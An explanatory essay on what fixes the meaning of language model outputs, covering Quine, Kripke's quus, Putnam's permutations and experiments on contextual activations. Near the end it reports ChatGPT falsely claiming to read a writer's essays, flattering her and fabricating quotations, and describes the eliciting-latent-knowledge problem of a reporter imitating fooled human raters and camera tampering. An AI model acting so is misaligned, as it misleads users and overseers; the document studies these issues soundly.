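# What fixes the meaning of a language model's outputs when behaviour fits several interpretations

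## Why the same behaviour can fit several meanings

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. When one prints "The rabbit is in the garden", readers take the words to mean what they mean when an English speaker writes them. What makes that reading correct, if it is correct, is a question in metasemantics, the study of what gives words and mental states their meanings. An old difficulty in the subject is that several assignments of meanings can fit everything a human speaker has said. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extended this difficulty to machines. They asked whether each English word ChatGPT uses has the same meaning as when a friend uses it, and argued that fluent English does not settle the matter.

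An interpretation assigns meanings to a system's words and sentences, or contents to its internal states. The intended interpretation is the one that developers and readers take for granted, and it normally gives words their ordinary meanings in the language used. Most of the rival interpretations that philosophers have invented are absurd, and nobody seriously claims that they capture what speakers mean. They are interesting because it is hard to say what rules them out.

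### What training supplies, and what counts as evidence

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, over an enormous quantity of text cut into short pieces. At each point the network computes a probability for every piece that might come next, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. In post-training, developers train the network further to answer questions and follow instructions. Often a person or another program scores the network's answers, and the procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Neither stage requires anyone to attach words to things. The training text contains definitions, but those are also text. Many models now train on images as well, and whether that attaches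 words to things is disputed.

Behavioural evidence covers which sentences a system produces, accepts or rejects, and in what circumstances. It includes what the system would do as well as what it has done, so far as testing can show this. Extensional evidence is narrower and covers only a word's extension, the class of things the word is true of. Expressions with the same extension can still differ in meaning. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which differ in meaning but are perhaps true of exactly the same animals.

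Suppose a model correctly says whether each species in a zoological database is a creature with a heart. If hearts and kidneys always go together, its answers fit equally well with the hypothesis that it uses "creature with a heart" to mean "creature with a kidney". A question about an imaginary animal with a heart and no kidneys could separate the two. Similarly, "unicorn" and "goblin" have the same extension because both are true of nothing. But Quine (1960) observed in *Word and Object* that some sights would prompt a person to accept "unicorn" and not "goblin". Behaviour can therefore distinguish words that have the same extension. Three arguments, from Quine, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, concern what behaviour still leaves open.

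### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever translated, with no interpreter or related language to help. The linguist has only what strikes the speakers' senses and how they then behave to go on. When a rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" on various occasions and notes whether people assent or dissent. This requires already knowing which of their words means "yes". Quine suggested finding that word by repeating the speakers' own remarks back to them, since the reply this regularly draws is probably "yes".

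Quine used assent and dissent to define stimulus meaning, a substitute for meaning that he thought scientifically respectable. A sentence's stimulus meaning, for a given speaker at a given time, consists of the class of sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and the class that would prompt dissent. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit", each taken as a one-word sentence, have roughly the same stimulus meaning. Quine regarded that claim as a genuine hypothesis, either true or false. He thought that behaviour also fixes the meaning of a few logical words. For instance, an expression counts as negation if adding it to any short sentence that people accept produces one they reject, and vice versa.

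The difficulty arises when "gavagai" is used as a word inside longer sentences. It might be true of rabbits, of brief temporal stages of rabbits, or of undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet still attached to a living rabbit. It might also name the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a stage of it and many of its parts, and the same stimulations prompt assent on every reading. Pointing doesn't settle which reading is right, because a finger that points to a rabbit also points to a part of one.

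Asking about sameness does not settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to rabbit parts, because the linguist must first choose a translation for "is the same as". Suppose the linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, asks whether this is the same gavagai as that, and hears "yes". The linguist would take the answer as evidence that gavagais are whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But a rival who translates the same native phrase as "is part of the same animal as" can take the "yes" as a true remark about rabbit parts. Quine's own version uses rabbit stages instead of parts, with "are stages of the same animal" as the rival translation. In either case, a change in how one expression is translated compensates for a change in how another is translated.

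Quine drew two theses from such cases. The inscrutability of reference is the thesis that nothing in the speakers' dispositions to speak settles which things a word is true of. The indeterminacy of translation is the thesis that two complete translation manuals could fit all speakers' dispositions to speak and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences, some with opposite truth values. He thought this most likely for theoretical sentences such as "Neutrinos lack mass", which no observation directly prompts anyone to accept. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, explains that such manuals conflict in the sense that each works well by itself, but a translator could not in general switch back and forth between them.

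Quine never produced two such manuals. He admitted that doing so would mean repeating the whole labour of translating a language, and he wrote only that adjustments elsewhere could "doubtless" compensate for the difference between rabbits and stages. Critics have challenged him for not showing this. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that one rabbit has many parts, so a translator who swaps rabbits for parts must rework plurals, numerals and "same" case by case, with no guarantee that everything will come out right. According to Nimtz, Quine later almost entirely dropped this argument for a more mechanical one of the kind Putnam also used.

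A model that writes English is more like a neighbour than like Quine's foreign speaker, and English speakers interpret a neighbour by taking each word at face value. Quine thought that a neighbour's words could also be interpreted in several ways. A perverse and ingenious interpreter could refuse to take them at face value and credit the neighbour with bizarre opinions, without contradicting anything he was disposed to say. If that is right, a model's use of English words does not by itself rule out rival interpretations of what it means by them. Rane and colleagues draw this conclusion, and propose judging mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure instead of verbal performance.

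### Quus

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about a person's own words in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The account of his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) begins with someone who has so far dealt only with fairly small numbers. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person's "+" has all along stood for a different function, "quus":

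x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's past answers fit quus, provided that every number in those sums was below 57. For example, 2 quus 2 is 4, and 55 quus 55 is 110. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so anyone who meant quus by "+" and wants to keep using it in the same way should answer 5 to "68 + 57".

Kripke called the suggestion wild, and asked what fact about the person makes it false. The record of past sums cannot be that fact. A rule the person learned at school, such as "count out both heaps together", does not seem to be that fact either, because the person has applied "count" to only a limited number of heaps, and the sceptic can give that word a deviant reading too. Kripke considered other candidates, including the greater simplicity of addition, a mental image, a characteristic inner experience, and the workings of a machine that embodies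 the function, and rejected them all on the sceptic's behalf. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions. For example, "green" could instead mean "grue", which is true of a thing that is green before some chosen date and blue after it.

We can still test whether a person is computing quus, as just defined, by asking for 57 + 1. Someone who answers 58, and keeps answering in that way, is not computing quus. But the sceptic asked what the person meant in the past, and someone who answers 58 today could have changed meanings overnight. An interpreter can set this possibility aside by assuming that speakers do not change meanings without a reason.

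The sceptic can strengthen the argument by redefining quus. Nobody can add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the new quus matches addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. No answer the person would ever give then counts against the claim that they mean quus. Some philosophers reply by appealing to what the person would answer under idealised conditions, with unlimited time and memory. The sceptic's construction also works for a language model. A given model can take in only a limited length of text, so quus can be defined to differ from addition only for numbers too long to fit.

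### A permutation with three objects

The quus interpretation takes "+" to stand for a function that gives different answers from addition for some sums. Putnam found interpretations that change what words stand for without changing whether any sentence is true. He gives a proof in an appendix to his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda 1997) illustrates the idea with a toy example of three words and five objects, though three objects are enough.

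Let the world contain just the objects 1, 2 and 3. The language has one name, "Tib", and two predicates, "cat" and "black". On the intended interpretation:

- "Tib" refers to 1
- "cat" is true of 1 and 2
- "black" is true of 2 only

Now take the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. To get the permuted interpretation, replace each object by the one to which the permutation sends it, throughout:

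- "Tib" refers to 2
- "cat" is true of 2 and 3
- "black" is true of 3 only

All three words now stand for something different. The truth values of sentences do not change:

| Sentence | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Tib is a cat | 1 is in {1, 2}: true | 2 is in {2, 3}: true |
| Tib is black | 1 is not in {2}: false | 2 is not in {3}: false |
| Some cat is black | 2 is in both classes: true | 3 is in both classes: true |
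| Every cat is black | 1 is a cat and not black: false | 2 is a cat and not black: false |
| Everything black is a cat | {2} lies inside {1, 2}: true | {3} lies inside {2, 3}: true |
| Everything is a cat | 3 is not in {1, 2}: false | 1 is not in {2, 3}: false |

However many sentences we added to the table, their truth values would match on both interpretations. An object belongs to a class exactly when its replacement belongs to the class of replacements, so every sentence that joins a name to a predicate keeps its truth value. The same holds for a relation such as "chases", where we replace both members of each pair. "Not", "and" and "or" make no difference, because they depend only on the truth values of the sentences they connect. Sentences with "some" and "every" also keep their truth values, because the permutation uses each object exactly once, so if something is a black cat on one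 interpretation, its replacement is a black cat on the other. Longer sentences are built from these parts, so their truth values stay the same too.

So far this covers only the truth values that sentences actually have. A speaker who understands "Tib is black" also knows what would make it true, and Nimtz stresses that an interpretation that got only the actual truth values right would be worthless. But if we apply the permutation in every possible situation, the two interpretations match in all of them. Suppose that 1 had been black along with 2. On the intended interpretation, "black" would then be true of 1 and 2, and "Tib is black" would be true. On the permuted interpretation, "black" would be true of 2 and 3 and "Tib" would still refer to 2, so the sentence would also be true.

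Barr's *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* gives Putnam's general statement. If at least one predicate is true of some things and false of others in at least one possible world, then a second, different interpretation makes the same sentences true in every possible world. This condition is needed because no permutation changes a predicate that is true of everything or of nothing. The condition is enough for one-place predicates like "cat", but not always for relations. For example, "is identical to" holds of some pairs and not of others, yet every permutation leaves it unchanged.

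The results are stranger with real languages. "Cat" might be true of cherries, if there were as many cherries as cats. Nimtz describes a permutation that swaps each physical thing with the rest of the physical universe, so that "George W. Bush" refers to everything physical except George W. Bush. Swapping rabbits for rabbit parts is not a permutation, because a permutation pairs each thing with exactly one other, and a rabbit has many parts. For the same reason, a permuted interpretation leaves plurals, numerals and "same" unchanged, unlike Quine's reinterpretation of "rabbit" as rabbit parts.

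### Missing evidence and missing facts

These examples differ in what more testing could achieve. Interpretation is underdetermined when the evidence gathered so far fits several interpretations, though more evidence might separate them. Meaning is indeterminate when all possible evidence, or all the facts, fit several interpretations, so none is uniquely correct. Quus in its original form is a case of underdetermination, because it differs from addition at 57 + 1 and asking for that sum can distinguish the two. "Creature with a kidney" is another, because a question about a suitable imaginary animal can separate the interpretations. A permuted interpretation gives every sentence the same truth value as the intended one in every situation, so observing which sentences a speaker accepts can't distinguish them. The version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers beyond the speaker's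 reach is an intermediate case, because it disagrees with addition about particular sums but that speaker can never demonstrate the difference.

Quus-like and permuted interpretations differ greatly in their practical effects. If a model's "+" worked like quus, someone would eventually get a wrong answer from it, perhaps in a calculation that mattered. Developers therefore have good reason to look for rivals of this kind. Permuted interpretations don't carry the same risk of false answers, because none of them makes "The bridge is safe" true when the intended interpretation makes it false. They do cast doubt on whether the word "bridge" in the model's output refers to bridges.

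There could be a fact about what a speaker means even if no behaviour could settle it. Ruling that out takes a further premise, which Nimtz identifies in an argument shared by Quine and his student Donald Davidson. They hold that only the facts about how speakers behave determine what words mean or refer to. Since those facts are compatible with indefinitely many, radically different interpretations, they conclude that many different interpretations are equally correct. Quine accepted this conclusion in full, and wrote that in the choice between rival translation manuals there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

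Quine based his premise about behaviour on his view of science. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he held that there are facts about a subject only if the physical facts fix them. There are facts about temperature, for example, because the average energy of the molecules determines it. Quine took the physical facts relevant to meaning to be facts about observable behaviour, and he argued that these do not determine meaning.

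Kripke's sceptic rules out ordinary lack of evidence differently, by granting the person perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. The sceptic then challenges them to find the fact that they meant addition, and concludes that if they can't, no such fact exists. This goes further than Quine's argument because it allows inner facts from the start. The sceptic also requires the fact to show why 125 is the justified answer, not just to separate right answers from wrong ones. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact about meaning must provide this justification.

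Many philosophers reject these conclusions, including two of the people most responsible for them. Kripke called the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and offered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a way to keep talking about meaning without the facts the sceptic demands. Putnam did not accept radical indeterminacy of reference. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, he raised it as a problem for metaphysical realists, who hold roughly that the world is as it is whatever anyone thinks of it. Scott Soames says Quine's doctrines are widely respected as challenges but far from universally accepted. Bostrom found no good argument for or against the indeterminacy of translation, and guessed that any such indeterminacy is minor.

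Nimtz accepts, for the sake of argument, that behaviour alone fixes meaning, but replies that behaviour includes more than accepting and rejecting whole sentences. When people speak, they respond to particular parts of a scene, and things in the scene cause their utterances. If the animal on the mat prompts someone to say "cat", an interpretation on which the word is true of the rest of the universe leaves out that connection. He argues that only rather exceptional permutations still fit the behaviour once an interpreter takes such facts into account.

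Others think meaning depends on more than behaviour. They may add the speaker's internal states, the history by which a word reached the speaker, or a preference for interpretations that assign words to natural kinds of thing. Putnam objected that any added constraint is just more theory, as open to reinterpretation as the rest. Someone who accepts one of these additions can agree with every line of the table about Tib and still hold that "cat" refers to cats.

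## Deciding whether to interpret the sentence, the speaker or the internal state

Quine, Kripke and Putnam wrote about people, who usually utter a sentence because they want to tell someone something. An interpreter can't assume this of a language model, so they must first choose what to interpret. Suppose a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window". The interpreter could ask about sentence meaning, which is what the sentence means by the conventions of a language, regardless of who or what produced it. They could ask about speaker meaning, which is what the producer means by the sentence, if the producer means anything. Or they could ask about internal content, which is what a state inside the model represents, if it represents anything. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that people who credit a system with semantics may have in mind its words, its internal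 states or its understanding.

Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and internal content each require different evidence. Sentence meaning depends on how a community uses its words. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that "crepuscular" means "active during dawn and dusk" even if most English speakers don't know how to use it. Speaker meaning depends on what the speaker is trying to get across. Green imagines a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. The neighbour means the wolfhound, although "deerhound" is true only of another breed. To study internal content, researchers have to record a system's internal states, and ideally change them to see what happens. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, separates the question of internal content from the question of what the text means, since a parrot's brain could represent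 things even if its speech means nothing.

For a single output, the meaning of the sentence, what the speaker meant and the content of the internal state can all differ. Suppose a user has been describing a break-in at a cricket club, and the model prints the sentence about the bat. In English "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and this conversation favours the equipment. Researchers might still find that the model's internal state at the word "bat" was the one it normally has in conversations about flying mammals. The internal content, if there is any, would then concern the animal. The model, as the speaker, might have meant neither if it was not trying to tell anybody anything.

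### The argument from missing intentions

The sentence about the bat comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that a model's outputs lack sentence meaning as well as speaker meaning. On their view, words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

To show that meaning requires intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though none of her listeners would have interpreted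 her that way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same dependence in sentences without ambiguous nouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will assume that "she" is Maya. But "she" could easily be Sita if Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old compared with other five-year-olds, but false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention selects one reading in each case, and that without an intention no reading is right.

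A more general argument is meant to cover any sentences that contain nothing ambiguous or dependent on context. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. The speaker's intention settles which conventions apply, but only within limits. Sita could not use "boot" for part of a car when speaking to Canadians who she knows would misunderstand her.

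Hardly anyone thinks about conventions while talking, and small children speak well without the concept of one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to this objection that the intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal and needs no further thought about language. Such an intention depends on which internal state leads to the words, so it makes sense to look for one in a machine.

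Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models have no internal states that could settle what their outputs mean. A model processes text as tokens, which are strings of characters that occur often, whether or not they mean anything. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called a vector. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to equipment, so a state involving that vector could not settle what the model's output means. They add that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors indicates that the vectors stand for language. They also argue that training only adjusts the network to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to occur together. Finally, they point out that a partly random procedure picks each token of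 the output, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

They also reject proposals that a model's words get their meaning in some other way, such as through deference to the people who wrote the training text, through copying them, or through the role a word like "and" plays in reasoning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how a chatbot's outputs could seem meaningful even if they are meaningless. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone who saw the trail would automatically read it as being about either the animal or the piece of sports equipment, but would agree, if pressed, that it has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that a reader supplies by this sort of pretence "ersatz" meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints "Yes, a bat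 is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". The reader takes "bat" to denote the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and plainly untrue. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think no fact makes this reading correct, but a reader who adopts it still learns something true. Mallory had already proposed that chatbot text is literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe, and that people who play the game need not be deluded.

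### Whether the vector for a word changes with context

The claim about vectors is the easiest part of this argument to check. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. A transformer first looks up one fixed vector for each token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens, and the layer computes a new list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that all occurrences of a word such as "current" start from the same vector, apart from differences due to position, whether the subject is electricity or the sea. If their activations differ in later layers, the difference must come from the context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore right about the vector the model looks up, but the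 model computes its output from the later activations, which can vary with context.

A model that writes one token after another computes each activation only from that token and the text before it. If "A bat is stuck in the window" begins the text, the activation at "bat" will be the same whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat, because only "A" comes before it. An earlier question about flying mammals or cricket could make the activations differ.

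In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for such differences in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They used 504 pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the two uses of the repeated word were, and Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's activations for that word. These distances explained 15% of the variation in people's ratings in the smallest model and about 60% in the best, not far below the human level of 64%. Rivière and Trott also identified parts of the attention mechanism that connect "lamb" to "marinated". When they disabled these parts, the models, especially the smallest, became worse at separating the senses.

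To see whether the differences affect what a model writes, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, swapped activations between sentences. In two of their three models, for example, they swapped the activation at "bank" in "The steep bank holds the water" with the one at "bank" in "The local bank holds my money". They then checked how many of the ten likeliest next tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the activation. Across all three models, for words with unrelated senses, the average match was between 23% and 34% for swaps in early layers, between 66% and 79% in middle layers and at least 95% in late layers. The middle layers give better evidence than the late ones that the model goes on to use the information in the activation, because little computation remains between a late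 activation and the prediction.

These experiments have limits. Scott and colleagues kept only sentence pairs that already led to clearly different predictions. "Bat" was a candidate word but failed their checks for all three models, so they have no result for it. Some of their pairs differ in grammar as well as sense, like "read my book" and "book a flight", so a swapped activation may carry both differences. Activations also don't fall neatly into one group for each dictionary sense. Marques and colleagues cite work by Mosolova and colleagues in which no fully automatic method of sorting a word's uses by sense did better than putting them all in one group.

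The results still refute the claim that a model's internal state at an ambiguous word is the same whatever the word's sense. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention, Sita's "bat" referred to an animal because one of two possible inner states led to her words, and different inner states can lead to a model's words too. The experiments do not show that any of these states is about river banks or money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, and Putnam's permutations can be applied to activations as easily as to words. That part of their objection survives, but it concerns internal content.

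Their other reasons are weaker. Tokens do not line up with meaningful words, but neither does the sound of speech. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, note that the same stream of sound could be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", and listeners have to work out which. The randomness comes from the procedure that picks a token from the probabilities the network has computed, and engineers can reduce it without altering the network. Søgaard observes that whether a system trained only on prediction can acquire meanings is an empirical question, which a description of the training cannot settle.

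### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić share the doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Post-training favours text that people are likely to prefer, and nothing in it guarantees that a chatbot will consistently choose text that conveys one particular claim over text that conveys another. Yet they think that chatbots' outputs are meaningful. They present the difficulty as three propositions that cannot all be true:

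1. Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
2. Chatbots' outputs are meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's outputs are meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute intentions to ChatGPT, along with knowledge, beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, in people or in machines.

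Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6pm. He looks at his watch, which shows 4pm, points at the room he thinks is Mary's and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at 7pm, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. They conclude that the doctor's words had a meaning he did not intend. If meaning had to match intention, he would have said nothing meaningful, and neither he nor the nurse would accept that.

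The case shows that words can mean something other than what the speaker had in mind, but Dr X still intended to speak English and to give an instruction about a patient, so it does not show that words would mean anything if the speaker had nothing in mind. A slip of the tongue comes closer to showing this. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and would lose a point in a quiz, even though they never intended to use the word "rats". They did intend to speak English, however, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's general argument was that an intention must settle which language is in use.

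Stone and Stojnić therefore replace intentions with the process that selects the word. Many psychologists think that people store words in a mental network. Wanting to mention a dog activates "dog" most strongly, but also "cat" and "bark", and people occasionally say the wrong word. Words with the same spelling can be separate items in this network. "Racket" in the sporting sense comes from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" in the sense of noise began as an imitation of the sound. Stone and Stojnić think that training gives a model something similar, because the activations for "racket" when it appears near words like "tennis" and "serve" become separated from those when it appears near "din" and "banging". Once a suitable process has selected a word, the word has its ordinary meaning. In the same way, a chess program's output counts as a move in chess without the program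 intending to follow the rules.

Sita's mistake about the bat is consistent with both accounts. Stone and Stojnić can agree that she said something false, because the word her mind selected was the one for the animal. Both accounts hold that the meaning of "bat" depends on the inner process that produced it, but they disagree over whether that process must involve an intention. Since Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, the two sides are closer than their opposite conclusions suggest. A model's context-dependent activations are relevant evidence on both accounts.

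Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language determine what a pronoun refers to, whereas others attribute this to the speaker's intentions. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. Their best example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers tend to think that the writer has mistakenly used "her" for Reagan, even though the sentence would make perfect sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. If they were only trying to work out the writer's intention, they ought to choose Thatcher. This is good evidence that rules constrain pronouns more than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow. But the sentence about Phil and Stanley still has two readings, and something has to determine how its two halves are related.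 If a model produced the sentence, an interpreter would again have to look at the process that produced it.

Green defends sentence meaning with fewer assumptions. A person who knows some Swahili grammar but not the words can say something true with "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks". Language models are also sensitive to grammar, so Green thinks they produce real words with their usual meanings, unlike dust that settles by chance in the shape of a sentence. He argues that the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues are wrong to infer from a model's lack of communicative intent that its text has no linguistic meaning. However, sensitivity to grammar can't determine which kind of bat is stuck in the window because, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, both words are nouns that fit the same grammatical positions. Green's argument supports only the weaker conclusion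 that the sentence has one of its English meanings.

### Falsehood, flattery and fabrication

Stone and Stojnić call the outputs meaningful, but not to defend chatbots. They think that critics of chatbots need the outputs to have meanings, and they illustrate this with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. Guinzburg had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one of them "a stunning piece" and claimed to be reading "every word", though it had not retrieved any of the essays. It also attributed lines to her that she had never written.

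The obvious complaints about this conversation all assume that ChatGPT's text means something. Its claim to be reading the essays can be false only if it is a claim about reading. Flattery is text that fits what the user hopes or believes, and recognising it requires knowing what the text means. Calling a quotation fabricated assumes that the text attributes particular words to Guinzburg. Critics could avoid these assumptions by complaining instead about text that readers are prone to misinterpret. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome. They also worry that, taken far enough, it would make the meaning of human speech depend on the listener too.

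A better reply for Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be that ersatz meaning is enough for criticism. They themselves say that the answer about flying mammals would be "obviously false" if "bat" denoted sports equipment. A critic who pretends that a competent English speaker wrote ChatGPT's sentences can call them false within the pretence, and a developer can count a model's errors in the same way. The two views have different consequences when readers disagree. Suppose a user takes "bat" to mean the animal, and the company that made the chatbot insists that it meant the equipment. One of them may be wrong about what the sentence meant on Stone and Stojnić's view, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about what it meant, so they can ask only which reading is more useful.

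Even if Stone and Stojnić are right about what sentences mean, the question of what the speaker means remains open. They deliberately set aside whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it prints that sentence. ChatGPT's claim to be reading Guinzburg's essays was false, but calling it a lie would normally imply that ChatGPT believed it was false and was trying to mislead her. Similarly, we can work out what would count as keeping the promise from the meaning of "I'll help you tomorrow", but not whether a chatbot that prints it has promised anything.

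The answer also depends on how demanding speaker meaning is. Many philosophers follow Paul Grice, who held that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, and think they are even harder to attribute to newer systems that write out their reasoning or rely on other programs. A model could fall short of Grice's standard and still have implicit intentions like Sita's, provided its internal states have the right content. One useful test would be whether a model keeps rewording a claim that a user has misunderstood until the user understands it. A model that did this reliably, across many topics and kinds of misunderstanding, would be a better candidate for speaker meaning than one that only printed true sentences.

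## Listing rival interpretations and testing them by behaviour

To test interpretations of a word against behaviour, an interpreter works out which sentences each one makes true, then looks for cases where the interpretations differ. Quine's and Kripke's rival interpretations are too strange to show how this might work with a working system, so a rival that could plausibly arise from ordinary training is a clearer example.

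### A door, a camera and a rater

Suppose a company trains a language model to say whether the front door of its office is locked. The model receives a picture from a camera and the electronic record from the lock. The people who rate its answers see only the picture. They ask about the door 1,000 times, and the camera works 980 of those times. The other 20 times, it is frozen on an old picture of the locked door, and in 8 of these cases the door is unlocked. The raters always trust the picture, and the model's answer always matches theirs.

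"Locked" is true of a door that is locked under the intended interpretation, and of a door that looks locked to the rater under a rival one. The table shows how many of the raters' answers are true under each interpretation.

| Situation | Questions | True if "locked" means locked | True if "locked" means "looks locked to the rater" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera working | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Camera frozen, door locked | 12 | 12 | 12 |
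| Camera frozen, door unlocked | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 992 | 1,000 |

If the best interpretation were the one that made the most answers true, "locked" would mean "looks locked to the rater". A company that discovered the 20 failures might delete them from its data. The two interpretations would then tie, because each would make all 980 remaining answers true.

The choice between these two is underdetermined, but a test could separate them. Someone could unlock the door while the camera is frozen and see what the model prints. If the model had followed the lock's record in the 8 bad cases and answered "unlocked", 1,000 of its answers would have been true on the intended interpretation and 992 on the rival, the reverse of the actual scores.

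No such test can separate a permuted interpretation from the intended one. One permutation swaps the door with the doormat and leaves everything else alone. "The door" then refers to the doormat, and "locked" is true of the doormat exactly when the door is locked. "The door is locked" is therefore true in the same circumstances as before, and matching changes to the other words preserve the truth conditions of the other sentences. This interpretation makes 992 of the 1,000 answers true and all of the 980, and it will tie with the intended interpretation on any other data.

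### Eliciting latent knowledge

The door example is a small version of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, computes what a camera will show next, given its current view and a proposed sequence of actions. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera still shows it in place.

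To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must presumably represent the tampering in its internal states. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to read those states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, but they hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people cannot judge.

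To say exactly what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, where the probability of each variable's values depends on the variables that point to it. The people's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two very different reporters could then give the right answers in training:

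- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's variables. It finds the point where the predictor places the diamond, and reports whether that point is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes from the predictor only the actions and the video. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

Where people can tell from the video what happened, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This is why they tie at 980. When a person mislabels a case, as in the 8 bad cases, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not, so training favours the human simulator.

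Christiano and colleagues think trainers could deal with many such mistakes, for example by penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and by training another AI system to point out how that person might be mistaken. The acceptable rate of remaining errors depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it could learn direct translation from 10,000 examples, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The raters of the door made 8 errors in 1,000, which is equivalent to 80 in 10,000.

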